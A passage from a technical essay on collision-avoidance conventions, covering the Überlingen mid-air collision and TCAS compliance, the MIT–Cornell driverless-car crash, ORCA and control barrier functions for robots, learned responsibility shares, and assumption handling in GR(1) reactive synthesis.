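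A mismatch between two conventions can be dangerous even if each convention is sound. Under a Russian rule for aircraft converging at the same height, a pilot who sees the other aircraft on the left should descend, and one who sees it on the right should climb. Following this rule, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing would have climbed. TCAS instructed them to do the reverse because the Boeing was already slightly lower. Either system could have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. However, the Russian rule did not apply over Germany, and the investigators do not list it among the possible reasons for the commander's decision.

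### Causes and blame

German law directs the BFU to prevent future accidents and not to assign blame. It named two immediate causes:

- The controller noticed the conflict too late.
- The Tupolev's crew continued to descend after TCAS had ordered a climb.

It also named three systemic causes. The international and national rules, manuals and manufacturer's instructions for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Swiss air traffic company's management did not ensure that controllers staffed every open workstation at night. It also tolerated the practice of leaving one controller alone.

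The causes include two agents, a set of rules and an organisation. The Swiss company Skyguide received the most criticism and only the Boeing's crew received none, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

In a replay of the kind used to test automated cars, if the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The Boeing's pilots could therefore have prevented the collision, but only by breaking the rule that was supposed to protect them. They had no good reason to do so with the information they had, and the BFU concluded that they reacted correctly.

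The Tupolev's crew breached the rule that the other crew relied on, but their manual prohibited the manoeuvre in one place and gave the controller priority in another. The investigators found the commander's decision understandable from his point of view.

### Clearer rules and reversible orders

In October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller told them otherwise. In 2004 it added that the rules should forbid any manoeuvre against a TCAS order, and that TCAS should send its orders to controllers automatically. According to OPSGROUP's summary, ICAO now requires crews to follow the order unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft. This strengthens the convention because each crew has more reason to expect the other to comply.

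Engineers also changed the software so that it would rely less on the other crew. The TCAS version on both aircraft, version 7, could already reverse a pair of orders, turning "descend" into "climb" and vice versa. But it did so only if all these conditions held:

- At least nine seconds had passed since the first order.
- At least four seconds remained before the predicted collision.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
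- The reversal would give a larger gap at the closest point than the original orders, and one of more than 100 feet.

These conditions prevent frequent reversals, which could make pilots lose trust in the system. At Überlingen they also prevented a useful reversal, because the aircraft descended almost together and their altitudes still differed by less than 100 feet eight seconds before the collision.

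Engineers had developed a modification for such cases before the accident. When specialists simulated the encounter with this modification, TCAS reversed the orders, and the aircraft passed safely if the Boeing's crew complied. A later form of the modification is part of TCAS version 7.1, which Europe has required on large aircraft since December 2015. Version 7.1 checks whether each aircraft is following its order. If one is not, it reverses the complying aircraft's order and changes the other order to match.

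Reversal is a fallback guarantee for when a crew breaks the assumption, but it still needs time and one crew that obeys. It could also fail if the crew moving the wrong way corrected itself just as the other aircraft changed direction.

### How often pilots follow the orders

The fullest figures come from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Its analysts used 365 days of radar recordings from the busy core of European airspace, according to the slides in Drozdowski (2020), *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data*. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that pilots followed only 38% of TCAS orders in about nine million flight hours. In 58% of cases they either did not follow the order or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international federations of controllers and pilots, gives the share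 that flew in the opposite direction as 34%.

Some of these crews were probably slow to respond rather than deliberately disobeying. An aircraft that is already descending when TCAS orders a climb moves the wrong way until the pilot corrects it. Drozdowski and Michalski found that compliance was much better 12 seconds after the order, though crews still flew almost a third of the orders incorrectly. An earlier study estimated that pilots fail to follow only about 11% of orders, so the figure may depend heavily on how analysts measure compliance.

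If 34% of crews move the wrong way and crews respond independently, both crews avoid this in only about 44% of encounters where both have orders. This estimate is rough because two crews in the same encounter may not behave independently, but it suggests that the assumption behind the coordinated orders often fails, at least for the first few seconds.

This does not translate directly into a risk of collision, because TCAS issues orders in many situations where the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL found several cases in which poor responses coincided with much smaller vertical gaps, but too few for a statistically significant conclusion about safety.

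According to the summary in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, the study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. It also found that an average of 50 aircraft a day flew for longer than the rules allow with TCAS set to give only traffic warnings, so their crews would receive no climb or descend orders.

In response, airlines can use the guidance in IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* to check recorded flight data for how their pilots reacted, which supports the convention by making breaches visible. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre through the autopilot or flight director, and another that reduces the number of orders in congested airspace. Both functions make safety depend less on a surprised pilot's first reaction.

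### Talos and Skynet

In the Urban Challenge, the vehicles had no common system for avoiding each other. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held this race on 3 November 2007 at a disused air base in Victorville, California. Eleven driverless vehicles shared the streets with each other and human drivers, and had to obey California's traffic rules.

About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Talos, a Land Rover, collided with Cornell's Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe. The speed was so low that both suffered only scrapes and finished the race. Members of both teams then compared their logs, and Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, reconstructed the sequence:

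1. Skynet entered a junction beside some concrete barriers. Its software had drawn the lane too narrowly around the bend, so small sensor errors made the way ahead seem blocked. Skynet stopped several times, then reversed after detecting an obstacle that did not exist.
2. Talos was waiting behind the car that escorted Skynet. A software bug made its lane 3 metres too wide, so it drove past the escort instead of queuing.
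3. At the stop line, Talos detected no traffic approaching from the left. It planned a route around Skynet and began to pass it.
4. Skynet's software found a clear path again, and the car moved forward at about 1.5 m/s.
5. Talos turned right to enter its exit lane, close in front of Skynet. About half a second before the collision, its software could no longer find a path that ended in a safe stop. It began an emergency stop, but its emergency plan kept the steering from the last usable path, which led into Skynet.

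### How each car classified the other

Talos's software sorted objects into static and moving ones without trying to recognise vehicles, and it counted an object as moving only above 3 m/s. The threshold was high because a wall can seem to move when a car's own viewpoint changes. The software marked the road ahead of any moving object as off limits. Skynet was moving at half the threshold, so Talos treated it as a cluster of static objects and planned to drive through the space in front of it.

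Skynet's software tracked other vehicles, but its planner considered mainly those in its own lane or path. Talos was outside the lane Skynet had drawn, so the planner ignored it. Skynet's side sensors also gave poor information on position and none on speed. The software began tracking Talos as a moving obstacle only about one second before the collision, when Skynet had no room left to avoid it.

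Each car therefore relied on an unstated assumption at the junction. Talos planned as though a slow object would stay where it was, and Skynet planned as though a vehicle outside its lane would stay out of its way. Both assumptions worked in many other situations that day, but Talos's had already failed about 90 minutes earlier, when a German team's car, Caroline, crept towards it. Talos treated Caroline as stationary and tried to drive round it, and the two cars collided.

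Human drivers make a more cautious assumption about a stopped vehicle. Earlier in the race, organisers had paused Skynet in the wrong lane, and the driver of another robot's escort car mounted the kerb rather than pass close in front of it. The driver had enough room on the road but left extra space in case Skynet moved. Fletcher and colleagues observe that people prefer never to drive into the path of an occupied vehicle, even a stationary one.

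### Design faults and remedies

Fletcher and colleagues list seven contributing factors:

| Talos | Skynet |
|---|---|
| A bug that widened its lane | Sensor errors that created phantom obstacles |
| Inability to track slow-moving objects | No allowance for a vehicle moving beside it in a junction |
| No allowance for a stopped vehicle starting to move | A lane model that was too narrow |
| Too little freedom to leave its target lane | |

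"The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened" places the causes in the design of both cars and does not divide the blame between them. RSS, which Mobileye published a decade after the collision, would probably assign more of the blame to Talos, because it pulled in without leaving Skynet room. A replay would implicate both cars, since Talos would have passed safely if Skynet had stayed still, and Skynet could have moved off safely if Talos had remained in the queue.

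Apart from the lane-widening bug, the team members regard these factors as difficult trade-offs. For example, MIT had originally classified vehicles. In a test in June 2007, Talos briefly lost track of a car at a junction and then treated it as a new arrival, so Talos went first when it should have waited. MIT then switched to classifying obstacles as static or moving to avoid such errors, which created the blind spot for slow vehicles.

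Most of the proposed remedies would reduce a car's reliance on what others do. Software could combine motion tracking with vehicle detection, although when the researchers ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recordings, it found Skynet in only some of the images and mistook trees for vehicles. A car could also keep clear of the space around a stopped vehicle and, in an emergency, give up its lane position to avoid a collision.

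But even perfect detection shows only how a vehicle is moving now, which helps little if it keeps stopping and starting as Skynet did. Human drivers often use eye contact to settle who goes first. The drivers in the race could not do this with the robots, so some watched the robots' front wheels instead. Fletcher and colleagues therefore propose that cars broadcast their intentions. A car would start with very cautious assumptions about everyone else and relax them only for vehicles that had announced what they would do.

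This would create a new convention that would have to work while many vehicles lacked the equipment or sent inaccurate data. At Überlingen the two computers exchanged their intentions correctly, but the Tupolev's crew flew a different manoeuvre. A car that relies on broadcast intentions would also have to check that the sender is carrying them out.

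## Robots that split the effort of avoiding each other

MIT's and Cornell's cars collided partly because neither could tell what the other would do next. Robots that all run the same avoidance program have less need to guess or send messages, because each can calculate what the others should do. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a popular method for mobile robots, works this way. When two robots are on course to collide, each calculates the smallest change that would prevent the collision and makes half of that change.

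### The ORCA rule

ORCA uses relative velocity, which is robot A's velocity minus robot B's, or how A appears to move as seen from B. At each step, every robot does the following:

1. It works out the velocity obstacle, the set of all relative velocities that would lead to a collision within a set time τ if neither robot changed course. The set is a cone pointing from one robot towards the other. The tip is missing because a very slow approach takes longer than τ.
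2. If the current relative velocity lies inside the cone, the robot finds u, the smallest change that would bring it to the edge.
3. It restricts itself to velocities that make at least half of this change. If n is the direction of u, and v_A and v_B are the current velocities, then A may choose any new velocity v with (v − v_A − u/2) · n ≥ 0, and B any v with (v − v_B + u/2) · n ≤ 0.
4. Among the velocities that satisfy this condition for every neighbour, it picks the one closest to the velocity it would prefer.

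Subtracting B's condition from A's shows that the relative velocity changes by at least the length of u in the direction n. That takes it out of the cone, so the two robots will not collide for at least τ seconds. The guarantee has four conditions:

- Both robots follow the rule.
- Each knows the other's position, size and velocity exactly.
- Each can adopt its new velocity immediately and hold it.
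- At least one velocity satisfies the conditions for all neighbours. In a dense crowd there may be none, and ORCA then picks the velocity that violates them least.

### Doing too little and doing too much

Suppose two robots approach each other head-on at 1.5 m/s each. Their centres are 5 metres apart, and the robots touch when their centres are 1 metre apart. Their relative speed is 3 m/s, so they will collide in 1.3 seconds. The smallest change in relative velocity that prevents this is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 m/s, almost all of it sideways. If each robot makes half the change by swerving 0.3 m/s to its right, they just clear each other.

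Suppose B has drifted and changes its velocity by only 0.1 m/s. The total change is then 0.4 m/s, which is 0.2 m/s short of what is needed. Without another correction, the robots' centres would come within 0.67 metres of each other, close enough to collide. If the next correction comes half a second later, the shortfall has grown to 0.29 m/s because the robots are closer together. A again makes half of the change. If B again does only a third of its part, about 0.1 m/s is still missing. Frequent recalculation therefore lets A make up for much of B's drift, although A always corrects late.

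Unlike TCAS, which could tolerate a crew that did nothing, ORCA has no reserve, since it requires only the smallest change that works.

Robots can also fail by overcorrecting. Suppose each robot assumes that the other will hold its course, so each makes the whole change of 0.6 m/s. At the next step, each finds that the other has moved far enough aside to clear its own original course, and returns to it. This puts them back on a collision course, so they swerve again, and they keep oscillating while the gap between them closes. Splitting the change prevents this. If A returned to its original course, B's change of 0.3 m/s would not be enough to avoid a collision, so A has to keep its own half.

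The robots must also both swerve to their own right or both to their own left. If sensor errors lead one to swerve right and the other left, their sideways movements cancel out, as when two people meeting in a corridor step the same way. TCAS avoids this by coordinating over the radio.

The split need not be equal. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, describe later versions of ORCA that vary it. One version chooses the split that lets robots stay closest to their preferred velocities. The paper criticises this method for reflecting convenience rather than social norms.

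### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a more general way to keep a system safe. It measures the safety margin with a number h, which is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. For two robots, h can be the squared distance between their centres minus the square of the smallest distance allowed. The robots must then satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −k h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and k is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If it starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−kt) after t seconds, so it never reaches zero.

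In the example, h is 25 − 1 = 24. The robots are closing at 3 m/s, so h is changing at −2 × 5 × 3 = −30 per second. With k = 1, the condition lets h fall by at most 24 per second, so it is falling too fast by 6 per second. The robots can correct this by braking until they are closing at 2.4 m/s, which is again a total change of 0.6 m/s.

To divide the work, let q be the shortfall and give each robot a share, α₁ and α₂. Robot 1 must improve dh/dt by at least α₁q and robot 2 by at least α₂q. Together they satisfy the condition if

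α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1.

With equal shares, each robot slows by 0.3 m/s. If the shares add up to more than one, the robots brake more than necessary. If they add up to less, the margin shrinks faster than the condition allows.

If one robot keeps doing less than its share, the two eventually crash. Suppose B always takes a share of 1/6 instead of 1/2. When the robots are about to touch, the condition no longer allows them to approach each other, so together they must remove the full 3 m/s of closing speed. A removes its half, 1.5 m/s, and stops, but B slows by only 0.5 m/s and hits A at 1 m/s.

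*Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021) describes such conditions as a contract, because the whole system is safe if every agent respects its own condition. In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this guarantee for robots that control their acceleration and cannot change speed instantly. They set the shares to α and 1 − α and add a second condition that limits the closing speed as the margin shrinks. Their theorem requires that the robots start with enough room for their speed, that all of them always meet their shares, and that each is physically able to do so.

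### Who should take the larger share

Robots need to know their shares of the avoidance effort before they can rely on each other. According to *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019), designers can either fix the shares in advance, so that the robots need no messages, or let neighbouring robots communicate them. In *GJK-CBF* (2026), the designer may set the shares according to what each robot can do.

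Kim and colleagues tested this idea in simulation with five types of robot, some of which can move in any direction while others can only drive forwards and steer. Equal shares sometimes require a manoeuvre that a less agile robot cannot make. With 30 robots in an area 11 metres square, equal shares left a robot with no permitted action in 3.48% of cases, compared with 1.92% when shares were based on ability. For the forward-only robots, the rates were 13.5% and 6.6%.

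A robot could instead assume nothing about its neighbours and prepare for the worst they might do. The table compares this approach with the ability-based shares over 50 trials for each group size. A violation means that two robots came closer than their safety distance, not necessarily that they touched.

| Robots | Reached goal, shared effort | Reached goal, worst case | Violations per trial, shared effort | Violations per trial, worst case |
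|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.4% | 33.4% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 94.7% | 3.9% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 89.6% | 1.0% | 5.1 | 1.4 |

Robots that planned for the worst case mostly froze. Those that shared the effort got through, but they had more violations in dense traffic because the theorem no longer applies once a robot has no permitted action. The robot then brakes as hard as it can, a fallback with no proof of safety. The violations were shallow, averaging 1.8 centimetres with 30 robots.

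A robot can also adjust to how its neighbours behave. In Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022), *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, each robot bases its trust in a neighbour on how comfortably that neighbour satisfies the safety condition. It raises k as trust grows, which lets the two approach each other faster, and lowers k as trust falls. The method has to distinguish neighbours that put safety first from those that ignore others and those that try to collide, which is difficult because a cooperative robot may look uncooperative when a third robot is forcing it off course. Parwana and colleagues prove that changing k gradually keeps a system safe, but the proof does not account for limits on how hard a robot can brake or steer.

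### Learning the shares from human drivers

Designers can't assign human drivers a share of the effort, so some researchers estimate each driver's share from recordings. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) start from an even split and learn how much more or less than half each driver does. The adjustments must add up to at least zero, so that the drivers together still make the whole correction. In the model they trained on driving in Boston, the car behind generally does more than the car in front.

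They then used the learned shares to restrain a simulated car that accelerated too readily. The car violated the safety limit in 0.83% of tests, compared with 2.5% for an even split. With only 120 test scenarios, those rates probably represent one violation and three. A worst-case rule also had a 0.83% violation rate, but human drivers had broken that rule in 44% of the recorded cases used to check it, so it describes human driving poorly.

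The 2024 model from Remy and colleagues defines responsibility as willingness to depart from what one wanted to do. It predicts that two drivers will choose the safe pair of actions that minimises

γ₁d₁² + γ₂d₂²,

where d₁ and d₂ are their departures from the actions they wanted, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights that add up to one. A larger weight makes departing more costly, so it means less responsibility. If the drivers need a total change of 0.6 m/s and have weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the first changes by 0.48 and the second by 0.12.

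The model learned from pairs of people swapping lanes in a driving simulator. It assigned less responsibility to a faster car coming from behind, because the slower driver usually yielded. But when both cars started side by side at the same speed, either driver might go first. The model could give only one answer for each situation, so it predicted equal responsibility, even though one driver usually yielded to the other.

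### The 2026 probabilistic model

In April 2026 Remy and colleagues, at the University of Washington and NVIDIA, published a model that produces a range of possible weights with their probabilities. It is a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that generates varied outputs for the same input, and it works in four steps:

1. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, reads up to three seconds of movement for as many as six road users.
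2. It converts the scene into a probability distribution over a short list of hidden numbers and draws a sample from it.
3. Further layers turn the sample into a weight γ for each road user.
4. A final layer finds the actions that depart least from what everyone wanted, using these weights, while respecting the safety condition for every pair. It may break the condition at a high penalty if no actions satisfy it.

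The recordings don't include a measure of how responsible each driver was, so the researchers train the model by comparing the actions from the last step with what the drivers did and adjusting the earlier layers to reduce the difference.

They first tested it on artificial data in which two agents had weights of 0.8 and 0.2 half the time and the reverse the other half. The model recovered both patterns instead of averaging them. They then used five minutes of drone recordings from one busy junction, which gave about 30,000 data points. The table shows how well different versions predicted the cars' movements over the next second. A miss is a prediction that was off by more than a metre at some point.

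| Method | Average error | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that drivers ignore each other | 0.41 m | 49.3% |
| Weights that add up to one | 0.18 m | 10.1% |
| Weights between −1 and 1 | 0.21 m | 8.8% |
| Predict actions directly, without weights | 0.14 m | 1.3% |

Predictions were much better with responsibility weights than under the assumption that drivers ignore each other, but predicting actions directly was more accurate still. The weights are meant to explain behaviour, so some loss of accuracy may be acceptable. It is more worrying that the version whose weights add up to one gave every driver the same weight in every scene, yet had a lower average error than the version whose weights varied. This happened because most cars were driving at a steady speed. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned who yields to whom.

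The better evidence is a single example with three cars, using responsibility weights between −1 and 1. One car was already crossing the junction, a second was waiting for it, and a third was just arriving. The model assigned the crossing car little responsibility throughout. Its output did not at first indicate whether the arriving car would speed up or slow down, but it assigned that car more responsibility as it approached. This matches the convention that the first to arrive goes first, but the researchers chose the example.

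### What a learned share means

A learned share depends on a guess about what each driver wanted. The 2026 model assumes that everyone at the junction wants to drive at 10 m/s, so a driver who prefers 7 m/s will appear to be yielding even if nobody is in the way. Cosner and colleagues also can't tell from the recordings whether a driver slowed down by choice or to avoid a crash, so they assume the most responsibility that the recorded actions allow.

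Even a correct estimate describes a division of effort that may have been unfair. In *Responsibility and Engagement*, Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025) measure how much each party does to resolve a conflict, but say the measure alone does not show whether anyone behaved well. In one of their simulations, a robot comes up behind a slow walker, Alice. If the robot goes round her, her share of the effort is zero, which is fine because she couldn't see it coming. It would be unacceptable for the robot to have a zero share and leave her to jump aside.

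They also simulated a robot crossing a crowd. When the robot ignored everyone, the people typically did 99% of the avoiding. When it used the same avoidance method as the people, it typically did 33%. A model trained on data from the first case would learn that robots need not give way.

People also avoid robots differently from how they avoid each other, so shares of effort learned from human traffic may be wrong for robots. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* reports that pedestrians leave more space around robots than around other people, and more still when the robot is moving faster. *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* describes an experiment by Vassallo and colleagues in which walkers tended to yield to a robot even when they were in a position to pass first. When the researchers programmed the robot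 to avoid people as a human would, walkers treated it much as they would treat a person, which changed their share of the effort.

People's responses to a robot can keep changing over repeated meetings. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, describe a robot car that nudges into a lane to get drivers to make room. This works the first few times, but drivers may then learn to accelerate and block it. The researchers therefore have the robot predict how its actions will affect both people's immediate response and their later behaviour. In studies with 11 people and a drone, and 20 people in a driving simulator, this maintained the robot's influence better than earlier methods did over more than 25 encounters.

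Suppose a robot and a person must change their velocities by a total of 0.6 m/s to avoid a collision. The robot has learned that people usually contribute 0.4 m/s, so it contributes the other 0.2. If people come to trust the robot and contribute only 0.3, as some drivers may already be doing around robotaxis, the total falls 0.1 m/s short. Retraining on new recordings would raise the robot's share to 0.3 and restore the total, but it would also give people a reason to do even less. After several rounds, the robot might be doing nearly all the avoiding.

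A probabilistic model at least represents how uncertain the human's share is. Suppose avoiding a collision takes a total velocity change of 0.6 m/s, and the person is equally likely to contribute 0.12 or 0.48 m/s. The average is 0.3 m/s, but if the robot contributes the other 0.3, the total is too small half the time. To be safe in both cases, the robot must contribute 0.48 m/s. When the person also contributes 0.48, the total is 0.96 m/s, and if both respond by returning to their original courses, they can start to oscillate.

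## Controllers built on promises that the environment may break

The avoidance rules in the previous section came from engineers or recorded driving, and any proof of safety came afterwards. In reactive synthesis, a designer first writes a contract in logic, and a program then computes a controller that meets it or reports that none exists. The controller is correct by construction, so most of the remaining risk lies in what the designer wrote, especially the assumptions.

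Take a narrow crossing that holds one vehicle at a time. Two roads lead into it, each with a signal, and a barrier at the exit protects a footpath. The controller operates the signals and the barrier under this contract:

- It assumes that every vehicle which enters the crossing eventually leaves.
- It guarantees that the two signals are never green together, and that neither is green while a vehicle is in the crossing.
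- It guarantees that every waiting vehicle eventually gets a green signal.

Without the assumption, no controller could give the last guarantee, because one broken-down vehicle could block the crossing forever.

### From a contract to a controller

Synthesis programs treat the problem as a game. At each step, the environment first determines which vehicles arrive and leave, and the controller responds by setting the signals and the barrier. The controller wins if every possible trace that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee.

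For unrestricted formulas of temporal logic this computation can take doubly exponential time, as Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) note in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar made it practical in 2006 by restricting contracts to a form called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1:

(φ₀ ∧ □φ ∧ □◇φ₁ ∧ □◇φ₂ ∧ …) ⇒ (ψ₀ ∧ □ψ ∧ □◇ψ₁ ∧ □◇ψ₂ ∧ …)

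The symbol □ means "at every step from now on" and ◇ means "at some step from now on", so □◇ means "infinitely often". The left side of the formula describes the environment, and the right side describes the controller. Each side has a condition on the start, a condition on every step and a list of recurring conditions.

The crossing fits this form. A new vehicle enters only when the crossing is empty, so "every vehicle that enters eventually leaves" amounts to "the crossing is empty again and again". For each road, the last guarantee becomes "again and again, either nobody is waiting there or the signal is green".

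With one recurring assumption and one recurring guarantee, the standard algorithm looks for states in which the controller can always do at least one of three things:

1. meet the recurring guarantee now and start again;
2. get one step closer to meeting it;
3. wait, as long as the recurring assumption remains unfulfilled.

The algorithm has three nested loops, and its running time grows with the square of the number of states. The third option is reasonable when a driver is slow, because the controller cannot admit anyone else until the crossing is empty. But the algorithm does not account for why the assumption remains unfulfilled.

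### Winning by breaking the assumption

A controller for the crossing can therefore let one vehicle in and never raise the barrier. The vehicle can't leave, so the assumption is false and the implication holds vacuously. The controller has met its contract even though everyone else waits forever. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets hurt, and then injures one.

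The case also shows that the wrong party can be blamed when blame depends only on who broke an assumption. The driver broke the assumption by not leaving the crossing, despite being trapped there. Replaying the case with the controller raising the barrier would correctly place the fault with the controller.

GR(1) tools usually apply a slightly stricter rule: the controller must keep its every-step guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its every-step assumptions. For example, the controller can't turn both signals green now on the grounds that it will trap a vehicle later. The rule doesn't prevent the trap itself, because a controller that leaves people waiting doesn't break its promise at any particular step.

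Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe two robots in a maze of six cells. Robot 1 must keep visiting two opposite corners as long as robot 2 keeps visiting the other two. Walls force both robots through the middle. The tool slugs computed a strategy in which robot 1 waits until robot 2 has moved to the upper half of the maze, then enters one of robot 2's corners in the lower half and stays there forever. Robot 2 can no longer keep visiting both of its corners, so the assumption fails and robot 1 need not visit its own.

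Their repair adds a requirement called non-conflictingness, which says that after any finite run, the environment must still be able to fulfil its recurring assumptions. This rules out the permanently lowered barrier, and in the maze it produces a robot that lets the other one pass. The new algorithm needs four nested loops, but its running time still grows with the square of the number of states.

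Designers cannot get the same effect by adding another GR(1) condition, because such conditions apply to single traces. Non-conflictingness depends on whether the barrier would have opened for a driver who approached it, and a trace in which the driver falls asleep in the crossing doesn't show that.

The requirement is still fairly weak. A controller that raised the barrier only after a driver sounded the horn three times would satisfy it, because any driver could still sound the horn, but drivers who didn't know to do this would stay trapped. A stricter requirement is that the vehicles must be able to fulfil the assumption whatever the controller does. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* calls this condition rather strong, and no crossing where the controller operates the barrier would meet it.

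### Vehicles with goals of their own

Two automated vehicles could also share the crossing without a controller. Each vehicle's goal is to get in whenever it asks and never to be inside at the same time as the other. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2007) studies this problem for two computer processes that share a resource. Each process can raise a flag to ask for access, and both can change a shared variable that records whose turn it is. The table applies the paper's three versions of the problem to the two vehicles.

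| Version | What each vehicle's program must cope with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | The one program computed for the other vehicle | The vehicles alternate strictly |
| Competitive | Anything the other vehicle might do | No solution |
| Assume-guarantee | Anything the other vehicle does while achieving its own goal | Peterson's protocol |

Strict alternation fails if one vehicle stops requesting entry, because the other then waits forever for its turn. The competitive version has no solution because each vehicle might enter at any moment, so the other can never enter safely.

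In the assume-guarantee version, each vehicle may obstruct the other only if it still achieves its own goal. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the goals of vehicles 1 and 2, vehicle 1's program must ensure Φ₂ ⇒ Φ₁ whatever program vehicle 2 runs, and vehicle 2's program must ensure Φ₁ ⇒ Φ₂ whatever program vehicle 1 runs. The two computed programs must also achieve both goals when they run together.

The algorithm's solution is Peterson's protocol, a method programmers already knew for sharing a resource. A vehicle raises its flag, gives the turn to the other vehicle, and waits only while the other's flag is up and it is the other's turn. If both raise their flags at once, the one that gave the turn away last waits.

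Vehicle 1's guarantee holds even if vehicle 2 learns an entirely new program, as long as vehicle 2 still achieves its own goal. The guarantee fails if vehicle 2 no longer tries to avoid collisions, because it may then give up its own goal to get in first.

Sometimes two components can work together even though no assume-guarantee solution exists. In an example from *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, the first component must send a signal again and again, but never at two steps in a row. The second must repeat each signal one step later and never stay silent for two steps in a row. The second component can do this if the first component signals at every other step. If an update changes that to every third step, the first component still meets its requirement, but the second can no longer meet both of its own.

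### What survives a breach

Non-conflictingness stops a controller from causing a breach, but the environment can also break an assumption on its own. Suppose the contract for the crossing also assumes that two vehicles never arrive at the same step, and guarantees each vehicle a green signal at the next step. Two vehicles arriving together would break that assumption.

*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) uses the same pattern of requests and grants to give an example of a controller that meets the contract but reacts to one double request by refusing all requests from then on. At the crossing, one brief breach would leave both signals red forever. This is safe in the narrow sense that nobody collides, but nobody could use the crossing again.

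They call a controller robust if finitely many breaches by the environment lead to only finitely many by the controller. To enforce this, their tool RATSY marks each step where either side breaks a condition that should always hold. It then adds the requirement that the controller's errors eventually stop if the environment's do. A robust controller for the crossing lets one of the two vehicles through, makes the other ask again, and then continues as normal.

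Robustness is expensive. The table gives the size of the computed controller, in lines of hardware code, and the time needed to compute it.

| Request lines | Size, ordinary | Size, robust | Time, ordinary | Time, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 501 | 0.04 s | 0.15 s |
| 5 | 324 | 5,614 | 0.18 s | 11 s |
| 10 | 1,072 | 90,215 | 0.81 s | 58 min |
| 15 | 2,215 | 6.2 million | 3.3 s | 7.3 h |

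The definition also sets no limit on how many errors may follow a breach. In simulations the controllers usually made one error or none, but a controller that made a thousand would still count as robust. *Synthesizing robust systems* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) therefore requires the controller to recover with as few errors as possible and, if a recurring assumption fails, to meet as many guarantees as it can. For instance, if a vehicle never leaves the crossing, the controller can no longer serve the two roads but can still keep the signals red.

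Ehlers and Topcu pursue the stricter goal of controllers that make no errors if breaches are rare enough. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* explains their notion of k-resilience. A k-resilient controller keeps every guarantee if at most k breaches occur between quiet periods that are long enough for it to recover.

Suppose that vehicles clear the crossing in one step and that the controller must give each a green signal within two steps, on the assumption that at most one vehicle arrives at each step and every tenth step has no arrivals. If two arrive together, one gets green at the next step and the other at the step after. Later vehicles may wait two steps instead of one until a step without arrivals clears the backlog, but the controller still keeps its guarantee. If another pair arrives before the backlog clears, one vehicle has to wait three steps, so the controller is resilient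 to one breach but not to two.

The slack in this example came from loosening the guarantee from one step to two. Designers often have to choose which assumptions should have such slack, and Ehlers and Topcu's method lists all the best combinations of breaches that a controller can tolerate. Designers can instead add recovery moves to a finished controller, which is simpler, but the controller's normal behaviour then does nothing to prepare for a breach.

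### Rewriting the contract

A breach may also show that the assumption was wrong from the start. Georgescu and colleagues use the observed breach to weaken the assumption, and they weaken the guarantees only if no controller could meet them under the weaker assumption. Their main example is a device that shares a data bus, but it carries over to the crossing. Suppose the designer assumed that the crossing is always open and guaranteed that no signal is green while the crossing is closed. Roadworks that close the crossing would then breach the assumption.

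In the original example, an earlier repair method deletes both the assumption and the guarantee. At the crossing, the new controller could then send vehicles into the roadworks. Georgescu and colleagues instead replace "always open" with "open again and again". This keeps every guarantee, because the contract guarantees only that waiting vehicles will eventually get through. Their method preserved all the original guarantees in their case studies.

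The method restores a valid proof by choosing an assumption that is harder to refute, but the new assumption is still a guess. The designer has seen the crossing close once, which doesn't show that it will always reopen, and no finite record could refute the claim that it will.

### Guarantees that weaken by degrees

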